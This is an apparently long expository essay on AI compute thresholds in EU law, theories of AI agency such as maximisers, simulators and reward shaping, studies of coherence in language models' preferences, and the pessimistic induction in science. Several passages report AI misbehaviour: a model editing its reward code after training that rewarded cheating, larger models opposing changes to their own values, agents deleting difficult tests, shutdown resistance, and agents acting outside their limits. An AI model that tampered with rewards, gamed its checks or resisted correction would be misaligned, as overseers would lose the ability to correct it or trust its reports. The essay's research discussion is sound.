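The change affected training too. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, which had come out six months earlier. Each previous major GPT model had used more than the one before it. Epoch thought that extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model had become a better use of resources than a larger initial training run. OpenAI had not published the figures, so this was an inference. Epoch also expected the drop to be temporary, because developers would scale up reinforcement learning as well. Anyone who had judged GPT-5 by the size of its training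 run would have expected it to be weaker than GPT-4.5.

### A threshold in law

By then, European law also linked a model's capabilities to the computing power used to train it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Under Hoffmann's advice, a developer would use 10^25 operations to train a model with about 290 billion parameters on nearly 6 trillion tokens of text.

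Legislators had sensible reasons to count operations. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, while nobody can measure a model's capabilities until it exists. The threshold also spares small companies, which can't afford such training runs. But it is a good proxy for danger only while a model's capabilities depend mainly on the computing power used to train it.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considered what would happen if developers used extra computing power when a model answers users. A model below the threshold could then perform like one above it. Stolen or freely published models would be less dangerous, because getting the best out of them would still take a great deal of hardware. The first systems to match human workers might also be too expensive to run in large numbers, giving society more time to adjust.

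If developers instead use long reasoning to produce better training material for the next model, Ord thought the effects were much harder to predict and could range from a return to the old pattern of growth to a rapid cycle in which each model improves its successor. The AI Act deals with this case better because, under its preamble, generating artificial training data and later fine-tuning both count towards the total computation used for training.

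The Chinese company DeepSeek had already provided an example of the first problem with R1, released in January 2025, which roughly matched o1 on the mathematics competition. Its base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The reinforcement learning that followed probably added too little to reach it.

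The European Commission can change the threshold, and it can also designate a model below it on other grounds, such as test results or the number of users. Lowering the threshold would catch more models like R1, along with many that pose no comparable risk. Designating models individually is more accurate, but it requires officials to find out what each model can do, and the threshold was supposed to identify which models were worth examining.

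## Whether AI systems are agents, simulators or social technologies

Knowing what an AI system can do is not enough to predict what it will do when left to work on a task alone. Before language models existed, most writers who worried about this pictured an advanced AI as an expected-utility maximiser, an agent that values outcomes consistently and always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted value. Since 2022, others have described language models as simulators of characters, as bundles of habits shaped by rewards, or as a technology for passing on human culture. These descriptions lead to different predictions, and researchers have begun to test some of them.

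### The maximiser

An expected-utility maximiser picks the action a with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) U(o)

The sum is over the possible outcomes o. P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and the utility U(o) measures how much the agent values o. Suppose one action has a 90 per cent chance of an outcome with utility 10, and otherwise the utility is 0. Its expected utility is 9, so the agent prefers it to an action that is certain to produce an outcome with utility 8.

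Economists had long modeled choices as maximizing expected utility, and in 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this model to advanced AI. He argued that even a robot built to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being switched off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources, because each would help it win more games. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly argued that a superhuman AI would be dangerous unless its values closely matched ours.

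The best-known illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser. *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a version in which people ask a very powerful AI for exactly one million paperclips. The AI makes them, counts them repeatedly, and finally turns the solar system into equipment for counting more accurately. If U is 1 when there are exactly a million paperclips and 0 otherwise, and the AI is 99.99 per cent sure of its count, another check might raise EU from 0.9999 to 0.99999. Since U depends only on the number of paperclips, the AI will sacrifice anything else for this tiny gain.

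These writers wanted to make predictions about machines that nobody had designed yet. They had no code or training to examine, so they asked what all highly competent agents would have in common. That was a sensible way to start, but it made their predictions depend on very general claims about rational choice.

### From coherence to power

The argument has five steps:

1. An agent with inconsistent preferences wastes things that it values.
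2. A very capable agent will avoid such waste, so its choices will maximise expected utility for some U.
3. It will therefore pursue a goal in the world and push that goal as far as it can.
4. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for an agent that stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged and gains resources and power.
5. A powerful enough agent will therefore take control away from people, unless its goal happens to include their welfare.

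In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky supports the first step with someone who keeps paying for taxis. Suppose she prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and will pay $20 to reach a city she prefers. Starting in San Francisco, she takes a taxi to Berkeley, another to San Jose and a third back to San Francisco. She has spent $60 to get back to where she started, and she is ready to set off again. Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function fits her preferences, because it would have to satisfy

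U(San Francisco) < U(Berkeley) < U(San Jose) < U(San Francisco)

The argument doesn't tell her which city to prefer. Any consistent order would stop the losses.

An agent needs more than non-circular preferences to maximise expected utility. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices maximise expected utility for some utility function U if its preferences meet a short list of conditions. One of them, completeness, requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

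The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the second step in 2023, in *There are no coherence theorems*. Writers on AI safety often cite theorems that supposedly show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow a strategy worse than another available to it. Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. The cited theorems assume that an agent has complete preferences and don't prove that it loses anything by lacking them.

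An agent may have no preference between a painting and a box of old letters, even when $10 is added to either. It isn't exactly indifferent, because then the extra $10 would decide the matter. Such an agent might swap the painting and $10 for the letters, and later swap the letters for the painting alone, which leaves it $10 worse off. Thornley points out that the agent can prevent this by never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. It would then keep the letters, and nobody could make it lose money through such trades, even though it still has no complete ranking of its options.

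A commenter on *there are no coherence theorems* replied that Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness itself. Thornley seems right about what the theorems show, but his rule also makes the agent look more like a maximiser over time. Once it has given up the painting and $10 for the letters, it acts as though it preferred the letters to the painting. Thornley has since proposed using incompleteness. If developers could train an agent to have no preference between an early shutdown and a late one, it would have little reason to resist being shut down.

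Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had objected to the third step in 2018. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument, any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so maximising a utility function doesn't imply having a goal. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that gives 1 to the history in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to every other history. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise concludes that any record of behaviour is consistent with coherence. The taxi passenger's choices, for instance, are coherent if she enjoys the rides.

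The classic argument therefore needs the further assumption that the agent's utility depends on the future state of the world, such as how many paperclips it contains. Agents can be very capable without such preferences. AlphaZero plays superhuman chess, but because it considers only legal moves, it has no preferences about anything beyond the board. Omohundro's imagined chess robot was dangerous because it also reasoned about its off switch and other people's computers.

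Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, tried to defend the old argument against Shah. The claim in her title is weaker than the third step, because a force toward goal-directed behavior may not determine the outcome. An agent that already wants something, and notices that its inconsistencies are getting in the way, has a reason to remove them. Its developers have the same reason if it is wasting their money. This plausibly explains why agents might become more consistent about the things they want, but not why they would want anything on the scale of the solar system.

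The fourth step, known as instrumental convergence, has a simple mathematical basis. Suppose an agent gets one outcome if it is shut down, but can choose among three others if it stays on. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, it must stay on to get its top-ranked outcome three times out of four. Alex Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021.

In 2024 the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined how an agent with random goals would tend to act. He found a bias towards keeping options open, leaving less to chance and protecting its present desires, but no general bias towards acquiring resources or improving itself, which Bostrom had also listed. An AI Frontiers article reports his conclusion that the thesis has some truth in it but does not make catastrophe the default. Peter Salib, a law professor who co-wrote the article, had separately argued that a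 rational AI might not want to build a more powerful successor because, like its own developers, it couldn't be sure that the system it built would share its goals.

Gallow's result is a serious problem for attempts to derive the danger from rationality alone. It is less reassuring about particular agents, because a company that trains an AI to make money doesn't pick that goal at random, and resources help an AI make money.

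### Characters, habits and culture

Language models didn't fit the picture of an agent that has a goal from the moment someone switches it on. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, proposed that a network trained to predict text is better understood as something that can produce many characters. It will continue a conspiracy theorist's rant as readily as a physicist's lecture, without believing either, and any goals belong to the characters. janus compared the network to the laws of physics, which determine how a stone falls but have no goals of their own.

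Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed this view in *Nature* in 2023. One of their examples is the game of twenty questions. A person who says she has thought of an object has normally settled on one, but a language model that says the same may not have. Regenerating its final answer can produce a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier replies. They suggest that a conversation similarly narrows down a large set of possible characters without ever reducing it to one.

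The simulator model was built to explain networks that had only learned to predict text. Developers now train most language models further to play one character, a helpful assistant, and *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) cites experiments in which such characters correspond to stable patterns inside the network. For a finished assistant, the simulator model is therefore most useful for explaining lapses, when something in a conversation makes the network play a different character.

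Turner, who had worked on the theorems about power, offered a model of the further training in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Reinforcement learning, which inherited the behaviourists' interest in reward, sounds as if it must create something that wants reward. Turner argued that it usually doesn't. In a simple version, the system takes an action a in a situation s, receives a reward r, and the training program changes its parameters θ by

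Δθ = η r ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability the system gave to that action and η is a small step size. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which changing the parameters raises that probability fastest. A positive reward thus makes the same action more likely next time. The reward acts on the system from outside, and the system need not represent it at all.

A robot that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin could earn far more by taking over the computer that issues the reward. But if it never tries this in training, no update strengthens its tendency to do so, and it probably ends up with habits that concern rubbish. Turner's argument is limited because some kinds of reinforcement learning do make a system estimate its future reward and choose actions by that estimate, which brings it closer to a reward maximiser than his account suggests.

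Rewarded behaviour can also generalise further than developers expect. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, starting with flattery. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a version without this training never did in 100,000. Turner's model explains why the behaviour was rare and why it appeared only after earlier cheating. But nobody had rewarded the language model for editing this code, so it must have learned something broader than a list of rewarded actions.

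In *Science* in 2025, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued that large AI models are cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, rather than agents. A market price summarises what many buyers and sellers know, and nobody considers it an agent. A language model similarly summarises what people have written and lets others use it. On this view, the important questions are who controls the summary, who gets paid for the source material, and whether people's ideas become more alike.

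There is some support for the last concern. Wenger and Kenett found that language models' answers were much more uniform than people's, a result cited in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026). The social technology view is harder to apply to a system that works alone for hours, or to GPT-6 Astra finding the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. It is also partly compatible with the other models, since bureaucracies both pass on information and do things that nobody inside them intended.

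| Model | What it predicts that the others don't | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility maximiser | The system sacrifices more and more for the same goal as its abilities grow | Preferences that vary with the task or have no effect on behaviour |
| Simulator | Changing the character that a text suggests also changes the apparent goals | The same goals whatever the character |
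| Reward as a shaping force | Habits that earned reward in training continue after they stop earning it | A system that drops its habits at once for an untried way to get more reward |
| Social technology | The main effects depend on who uses and controls the system, and its users' work becomes more alike | Discoveries well beyond what people have written, made without their direction |

### Two measurements of coherence

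Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models for the consistency that step two of the classic argument predicts. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and had the models choose between pairs. They asked most questions ten times and varied which option came first, because some models tend to pick "A" regardless of which outcome it labels.

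They then fitted a formula that gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick x about 84 per cent of the time. A good fit means that one ranking explains the choices.

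The fit improved as models got larger. The largest models had circular preferences like the taxi passenger's in under 1 per cent of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes, compared with 25 per cent for an agent that chose by tossing a coin. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

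Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were more opposed to future changes in their own values, as Omohundro would have predicted. But they were also more averse to gaining power by coercion, contrary to the classic argument. So even if a language model has something like a utility function, that function can penalize particular means of reaching a goal.

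Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models' mistakes look like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. They used the split between bias and variance, but measured both by giving one trained model the same task many times instead of retraining it on different samples. They defined incoherence as

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

so 0 means that the model always fails in the same way and 1 means that its failures have no consistent direction.

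| | Mazeika and colleagues, 2025 | Hägele and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 23, from half a billion parameters to GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family up to 32 billion parameters |
| Task | Choosing between described outcomes | Science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to software, questions about safety |
| Repetitions | Usually 10 | Usually at least 30 |
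| What counts as coherent | Choices that fit one ranking | Errors that repeat |
| Effect of larger models | Circles fall below 1 per cent | Less incoherence on easy questions, the same or more on the hardest |

Incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took, in every setting. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty didn't fully explain the increase. When the researchers split the attempts at each question by length, the longer ones were more incoherent, though about equally accurate. The effect of model size was less clear, and the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that descends step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the correct target sooner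 than they learned to move toward it consistently.

Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But a model can have high incoherence, as they measure it, and still do excellent work. In the software tasks, each test either passes or fails. If a model fails a test with probability p, its error is p, its squared bias is p² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its incoherence is 1 − p. A model that fails one time in ten has an incoherence of 0.9, and one that always fails has an incoherence of 0. This link between incoherence and failure rate can't explain the difference in incoherence between longer and shorter attempts, since their average scores were similar.

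A bigger difficulty is that neither bias nor variance maps neatly onto having a goal. A model that has learned a wrong date will repeat it every time without pursuing anything. A burglar who tries a different window each night is unpredictable, but he still has a consistent goal. The researchers also chose tasks with clear right answers, where they thought training had aimed at roughly what people wanted. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve.

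The two sets of results don't conflict, because a model can rank kayaks and poverty rates consistently and still act erratically during a long repair. The maximiser needs both a stable goal and the ability to keep acting on it through a long series of steps. Hägele and colleagues also found that averaging several attempts reduces variance in inverse proportion to their number. Averaging is easy for exam questions but often impossible for actions in the world, since an action such as sending an email takes effect the first time.

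### Whether the preferences mean anything

Choosing between hypothetical outcomes has no consequences for a model, so Wang and colleagues made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models still chose more consistently and had stronger preferences. The models also shared many preferences. They tended to choose explaining concepts and to avoid giving ethical judgments or answering questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers estimated that models would pass over such a question for an otherwise similar one about 86 per cent of the time.

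Training that rewards pleasing answers could explain that last preference. But models also chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as alphabetising, than when it was creative, even though their training often rewards doing tedious tasks. The researchers conclude that training objectives don't easily explain many of the preferences. If so, it is hard to infer a model's tendencies from its rewards.

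Ajayi and colleagues instead tested whether a model that prefers A to B also prefers an improved A to B, as a consistent agent normally should. They took 100 statements from the earlier study, wrote six weaker or stronger versions of each, and compared all seven with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if it chose better versions at least as often as worse ones.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
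|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model did worse than the middle one, so consistency did not increase steadily with size. The test is strict, because one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. Seven different rates in random order would pass only once in 5,040 attempts on average, so even 25 per cent shows considerable order. Still, these results suggest that a utility function can fit a fixed list of choices well without predicting what the model will prefer when the options change.

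*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, asking each question on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models ranked the outcomes in broadly the same order across these settings, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would change a rate of ten lives for one to about four or about twenty-five. We would expect such shifts under the simulator model, since they occurred without anyone telling the models to play a different person. The stable broad order is harder to explain under that model, unless the simulated characters have a lot in common.

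The most direct test of whether a model is a maximiser is whether it works harder for what it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that seven models had consistent preferences, with a fitted ranking that predicted about 94 per cent of new choices. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. They promised each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that was either high or low in its ranking. Other language models judged the work without seeing the promise.

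| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models could clearly do better work, but offering them what they preferred made no reliable difference. A maximiser that disbelieved the promise would also ignore it, so the experiment doesn't quite rule out that the models are maximisers. However, they did respond to harmful outcomes, which came with the same kind of promise. The effect of calling a model "world-class" is also easier to explain if the model is playing a part than if it is calculating what it stands to gain.

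### Whether the classic arguments are obsolete

Salib and his co-author argued in AI Frontiers in May 2025 that important details of the classic arguments are out of date. The earlier writers held that intelligence and goals are independent, a claim called the orthogonality thesis. Many of them went further and treated an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which leave room for people. But a system that gets its ability by imitating people will probably pick up roughly human goals too. Salib and his co-author added that language models have become excellent at reasoning without becoming maximisers of any kind.

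Salib and his co-author still don't conclude that AI is safe. The reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models rewards correct answers to problems that a computer can check. AlphaZero learned in much the same way, and people often find its style of play alien. The more training rewards results over resemblance to human text, the weaker the argument from imitation becomes. Developers have come to rely much more on this kind of training since the paper was written, so its warning now deserves more weight than its reassurance.

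The article also argues that human-like AIs could be dangerous because, like people, they might have interests of their own and fight over scarce resources. Salib and his co-author would give sufficiently capable systems the right to own property, make contracts and bring some lawsuits, so that humans and AIs have more to gain from trade than from violence. The proposal depends on AIs having lasting interests. A system whose preferences shift between a news article and a video script would make a poor trading partner. Ajayi and colleagues similarly call coherent values a condition of trust.

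Defenders of the classic arguments reply that the arguments concern systems that can pursue difficult, long-term goals in the world better than people can, not chatbots. The leading companies are trying to build such systems, and customers want them because customers often know what result they want but not how to get it. On this view, a harmless language model shows only that nobody has built such a system yet. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which autonomous agents acted outside the limits set for them.

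The reply is logically sound, since a claim about one kind of system can't be refuted by studying another. But anyone who dismisses a polite chatbot as irrelevant can't then cite the utilities fitted to GPT-4o as confirmation. The reply also works better for the claim that capable agents will seek power than for the story in which an AI has a fixed goal as soon as it starts running. Today's systems acquire their tendencies gradually, and developers can test and retrain them along the way. Researchers have largely set aside the fixed-goal story, although nobody has shown that such a machine is impossible.

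Researchers still disagree about whether an agent can pursue a distant result very effectively and also care how it gets there. Many people won't lie even when they would profit and are sure nobody would find out, and they can still be good employees. An AI like this is mathematically possible, because a utility function can assign value to actions as well as results. But results are usually much easier to check than conduct. A developer can see at once whether a program passes its tests, but may need hours to discover that the agent deleted the difficult ones. If Turner is right about what reward does, every such case that a developer misses makes the next one more likely.

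## What past failures imply about present frameworks

Researchers gave up the hydraulic model of the nerve and the expert system, and more recently they have largely dropped the idea of an AI that has a fixed goal from the moment it starts running. One could infer that today's frameworks will be abandoned too. Philosophers call this inference the pessimistic induction, and they have debated it mostly with examples from physics and chemistry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, Leo Tolstoy made it as early as 1893, when he wrote that unless his own century was an exception, some of its science would one day look the way medieval scholasticism looked to his readers.

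### Laudan's argument

Philosophers have used past failures to argue against scientific realism, the view that well-tested theories are at least approximately true and that the unseen things they describe, such as electrons, exist. Realists argue that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) replied with examples of successful theories about things that do not exist. He counted a theory as successful if it had explained a wide range of facts and made predictions that came true. Theories of invisible fluids and ethers in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century physics met this standard, but physicists no longer believe in those fluids and ethers.

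Laudan's full list also includes the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine, and phlogiston. He estimated that for every highly successful past theory whose objects we still believe in, there were half a dozen whose objects we don't. The simplest version of the argument goes like this:

1. Most successful theories of the past were false.
2. Today's theories are successful in the same way.
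3. So most of today's theories are probably false too.

One problem is that we call phlogiston theory false because we trust modern chemistry, and the conclusion gives us a reason to distrust modern chemistry. Psillos, in *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, therefore reads Laudan's argument as a reductio, which starts from the realist's own assumption:

1. Suppose that today's successful theories are approximately true.
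2. Then many past theories were not, because they relied on things and mechanisms that today's theories leave out.
3. Those past theories were successful anyway.
4. So success is not a sign of truth, and the realist has lost the reason for believing step 1.

This version is more careful and concludes less. Today's theories may still be true, but their success would no longer show it.

Peter Lewis argued in 2001 that even step 4 doesn't follow. Suppose that only 20 theories in 1,000 are true, that all 20 succeed, and that 5 per cent of the false ones also succeed. That makes 49 successful false theories and 20 successful true ones. A successful theory then has a 29 per cent chance of being true, compared with 2 per cent for a theory picked at random. A long list of successful false theories may therefore show only that true theories were rare at the time. If half of the 1,000 theories were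 true, a successful one would have a 95 per cent chance of being true. On Lewis's argument, success is still evidence that a theory is true, but it reassures us about present theories only if true theories have become more common.

Laudan also observed that a theory can be about real things and still fail. The idea that continents move did badly for about thirty years, until geologists adopted a much-modified version in the 1960s. Neural networks had a similar history, which matters when counting failures in AI.

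### Unconceived alternatives

In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford proposed an induction about scientists instead of theories. Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among the ones they have thought of. Stanford argued that it usually wasn't, because scientists repeatedly failed to think of a later theory that the evidence they already had would have supported just as well. He gave eight sequences of theories as examples, including the one that led from humours to germs. He concluded that today's best theories probably have equally good rivals that nobody has thought of.

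Stanford's most detailed example is heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin suggested that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions*, objects that somebody had already conceived of the alternative. Gregor Mendel presented his experiments on peas in 1865 and published them the next year, though few people noticed until 1900. Stanford replies that what matters is whether the scientific community considers an alternative. He seems right, because Mendel's article could not help a biologist who hadn't read it decide in 1870 how far to trust Darwin's theory.

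Ruhmkorff, in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, makes a better objection. At most, the record shows that individual scientists are bad at finding alternatives that exist, which doesn't show that any exist now. If a lookout with poor eyesight reports no ships, we learn very little, but we gain no new reason to think a ship is there.

### Which theories to count

Laudan chose his examples because they supported his argument, so they can't show how common such examples are. Park (2019), in *The Absolute and Relative Pessimistic Inductions*, complains that Laudan and Stanford both relied heavily on theories that scientists discarded before the twentieth century. But Ludwig Fahrbach estimated from publication records that scientists have done at least 95 per cent of all their work since 1915. *The probabilistic no miracles argument* reports his estimate of at least 80 per cent since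 1950, and his observation that fundamental theories such as evolution have been stable since then.

In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Moti Mizrahi tried to replace the chosen examples with random ones. He searched three Oxford reference works, on chemistry, physics and the history of science, for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit". He then used a random number generator to pick 40 of the 1,046 entries he found, and sorted them by whether scientists still accept them. He had done something similar in 2013.

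| | 2013 sample | Later sample |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from | 124 theories | 1,046 reference entries |
| Number picked | 40 | 40 |
| Accepted | 72% | 80% |
| Abandoned | 15% | 7.5% |
| Debated | 12% | 12.5% |

These samples make it hard to believe that six theories in seven fail, but they are biased too, because modern reference works mostly describe what scientists now use. Someone sampling a chemistry textbook in 1770 would have found that chemists accepted most of it, including phlogiston. Names can also outlast theories, and a count of surviving words misses this. Mizrahi's accepted items include oxidation, which once meant combining with oxygen and now means losing electrons.

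The philosopher K. Brad Wray raised a more general objection to the optimists. Somebody in 1890 or 1950 could also have said that most science was recent and that most recent theories had survived, yet major changes followed both times. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that Wray treats science as equally far from the truth in every period. On his reasoning, general relativity is as likely to be overthrown as the crystal spheres were, although the evidence for it is far better.

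Park answers Wray with an analogy to boiling water. Heating water from 98 to 99 degrees doesn't make it boil, but it would be wrong to infer that one more degree won't either. Similarly, a small improvement could make a theory last. The analogy shows only that the pessimists' inference can fail. We know the temperature at which water boils, but nobody knows how successful a theory must be to become permanent. Park's better evidence is that most theories accepted in the twentieth century are still accepted, though many are young.

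### Theories already eliminated

Ruhmkorff thinks the pessimists also make a statistical mistake. If Hercule Poirot clears five of six suspects, he becomes more suspicious of the sixth rather than concluding that nobody committed the murder. Likewise, at most one of several rival theories about the same thing can be true, so each elimination should raise our confidence in those that remain, which a simple ratio of failures to successes doesn't reflect.

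A pessimist can reply that the murderer may not be among the suspects. Ruhmkorff models this with an urn that starts with n balls, one red and the rest white. The red ball stands for the true theory. There is a probability p that it leaked out before anyone started drawing, which represents the chance that scientists never thought of the true theory. After someone has drawn i white balls without putting any back, the probability of a leak is

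p / [p + (1 − p)(n − i)/n]

With 100 balls and p = 0.1, the probabilities are:

| White balls drawn | Chance that the red ball leaked out | Chance that the next ball is red |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 18% | 1.6% |
| 90 | 53% | 4.7% |
| 99 | 92% | 8.3% |

Both sides are partly right. Each failure makes it more likely that the next candidate is true, but also that the truth isn't among the candidates at all. If p were one in a thousand, the hundredth ball would be red with a probability of 91 per cent. The answer depends on how likely scientists were to think of the true theory, which is what Stanford and his critics disagree about. Ruhmkorff adds that real scientists discover new candidates as they go instead of starting with a full urn. No rule of probability determines how much confidence to shift when they find one.

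Ruhmkorff also argues that a pessimistic induction over all of science undermines itself, because it uses induction, a method of science, to conclude that the methods of science are unreliable. He has more hope for local inductions, which cover one field and one kind of claim. His example is a 2005 study by John Ioannidis of 45 medical articles, each cited more than 1,000 times. Later, more powerful studies contradicted 16 per cent of the articles outright and found that another 16 per cent had reported effects at least twice as large as those the later studies found. About a quarter had never been retested, and of the rest, 41 per cent failed in one of these two ways. One article, for example, had reported that vitamin E protects against heart disease, but a larger trial found no such protection.

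Ioannidis's induction is much better than Laudan's. Articles are easier to count than theories, and these articles used similar methods and came from a period of little more than a decade. Ioannidis could also explain many of the failures, for example by small samples and by testing many relationships until one looks significant. His induction supports the correspondingly narrow conclusion that we should be cautious about the first striking study of a treatment. It gives us no new reason to doubt that germs cause disease.

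### What survived of caloric

Psillos accepts that some successful, mature theories were false, but he argues that their success came from the parts that were right, which later scientists kept. This position is called selective realism, and the caloric theory of heat is a standard test of it.

In the late eighteenth century many chemists thought of heat as a weightless fluid, caloric, which nobody could create or destroy. One of the theory's successes concerned the speed of sound. Newton had calculated it as √(P/ρ), where P is the pressure of the air and ρ its density. For air at freezing point this gives about 280 metres a second, but sound actually travels at about 331. In 1816 Pierre-Simon Laplace explained the difference. A sound wave squeezes the air too quickly for heat to escape, so the air warms up and pushes back harder. The corrected formula is

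c = √(γP/ρ)

where γ compares the heat needed to warm air at constant pressure with the heat needed at constant volume. For air γ is about 1.4, which raises 280 to 331.

Laplace believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, but his calculation of the speed of sound requires only that air doesn't lose heat when it is compressed. Physicists no longer believe in caloric but still use his formula. This fits Psillos's account well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that nobody needed to believe in a material fluid, because weaker assumptions were enough to derive the successful predictions.

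The French engineer Sadi Carnot is a harder case. In 1824 he proved that the best possible efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the temperatures between which it works. He assumed that caloric passes through the engine undiminished, like water through a mill. That is false, because the engine turns some of the heat into work. Around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson kept Carnot's result but had to prove it differently, using the principle that heat doesn't flow from a cold body to a hot one by itself. Carnot's original proof depended on the false assumption, so he couldn't simply have left it out.

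Pessimists doubt that selective realists have gained much. Stanford (2003) called their successes "Pyrrhic victories". He later explained that we use present theories to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts made it successful, so the two judgments unsurprisingly agree. A physicist in 1820, without our present theories, would not have known which parts to trust.

Psillos replies that scientists can often find the source of a theory's success without knowing its successor. Before Einstein, astronomers knew that Newton's law, applied to the pull of the other planets, accounted for 531 arc-seconds per century of the shift in Mercury's orbit, and Einstein later explained the rest. The history of caloric also supports Psillos, since Lavoisier and Laplace wrote in 1783 that their measurements of heat would stand whether heat was a fluid or a motion of particles. But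 Carnot didn't see which of his assumptions he could drop, so scientists can't reliably tell in advance which parts of a theory will last.

Park objects that selective realists concede too much, since they would not look for the parts of present theories that will survive unless they expected the theories themselves to be replaced. That may be a fair complaint about physics, but the same expectation makes selective realism more useful to someone who wants to know which parts of a framework to rely on.

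### Counting frameworks for intelligence

A popular argument holds that the brain can't be a computer because earlier comparisons with machines failed. This is a pessimistic induction about models of mind, and a broader one would cover every framework for intelligence, from cybernetics to deep learning. Much of the philosophical debate about pessimistic induction also applies here, but two parts of it change.

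Laudan's argument reaches a conclusion about truth, but many frameworks in AI lost their following without anyone refuting them. We could infer at most from their history that researchers will one day stop working mainly from deep learning. They might simply move on to other problems, as people did with expert systems, which still worked on the tasks they had handled before.

The second is the effect of elimination. Poirot's reasoning by elimination works only if the suspects he clears stay cleared. But researchers dropped neural networks in the 1960s and again in the 1990s, and returned to them both times. Rival frameworks can also each be partly right, as AlphaGo showed by combining search with learning. So the failures of earlier frameworks support deep learning less than the failures of earlier theories of combustion supported the oxygen theory.

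Stanford's argument fits AI in a modified form. When Newell and Simon wrote in 1976 that their hypothesis had no specific rival, the main rival had existed for nearly twenty years, and Paul Werbos had already described how to train it. People had thought of the alternative but were not considering it. Studying neglected work, as well as trying to imagine something new, could therefore help identify what might replace deep learning.

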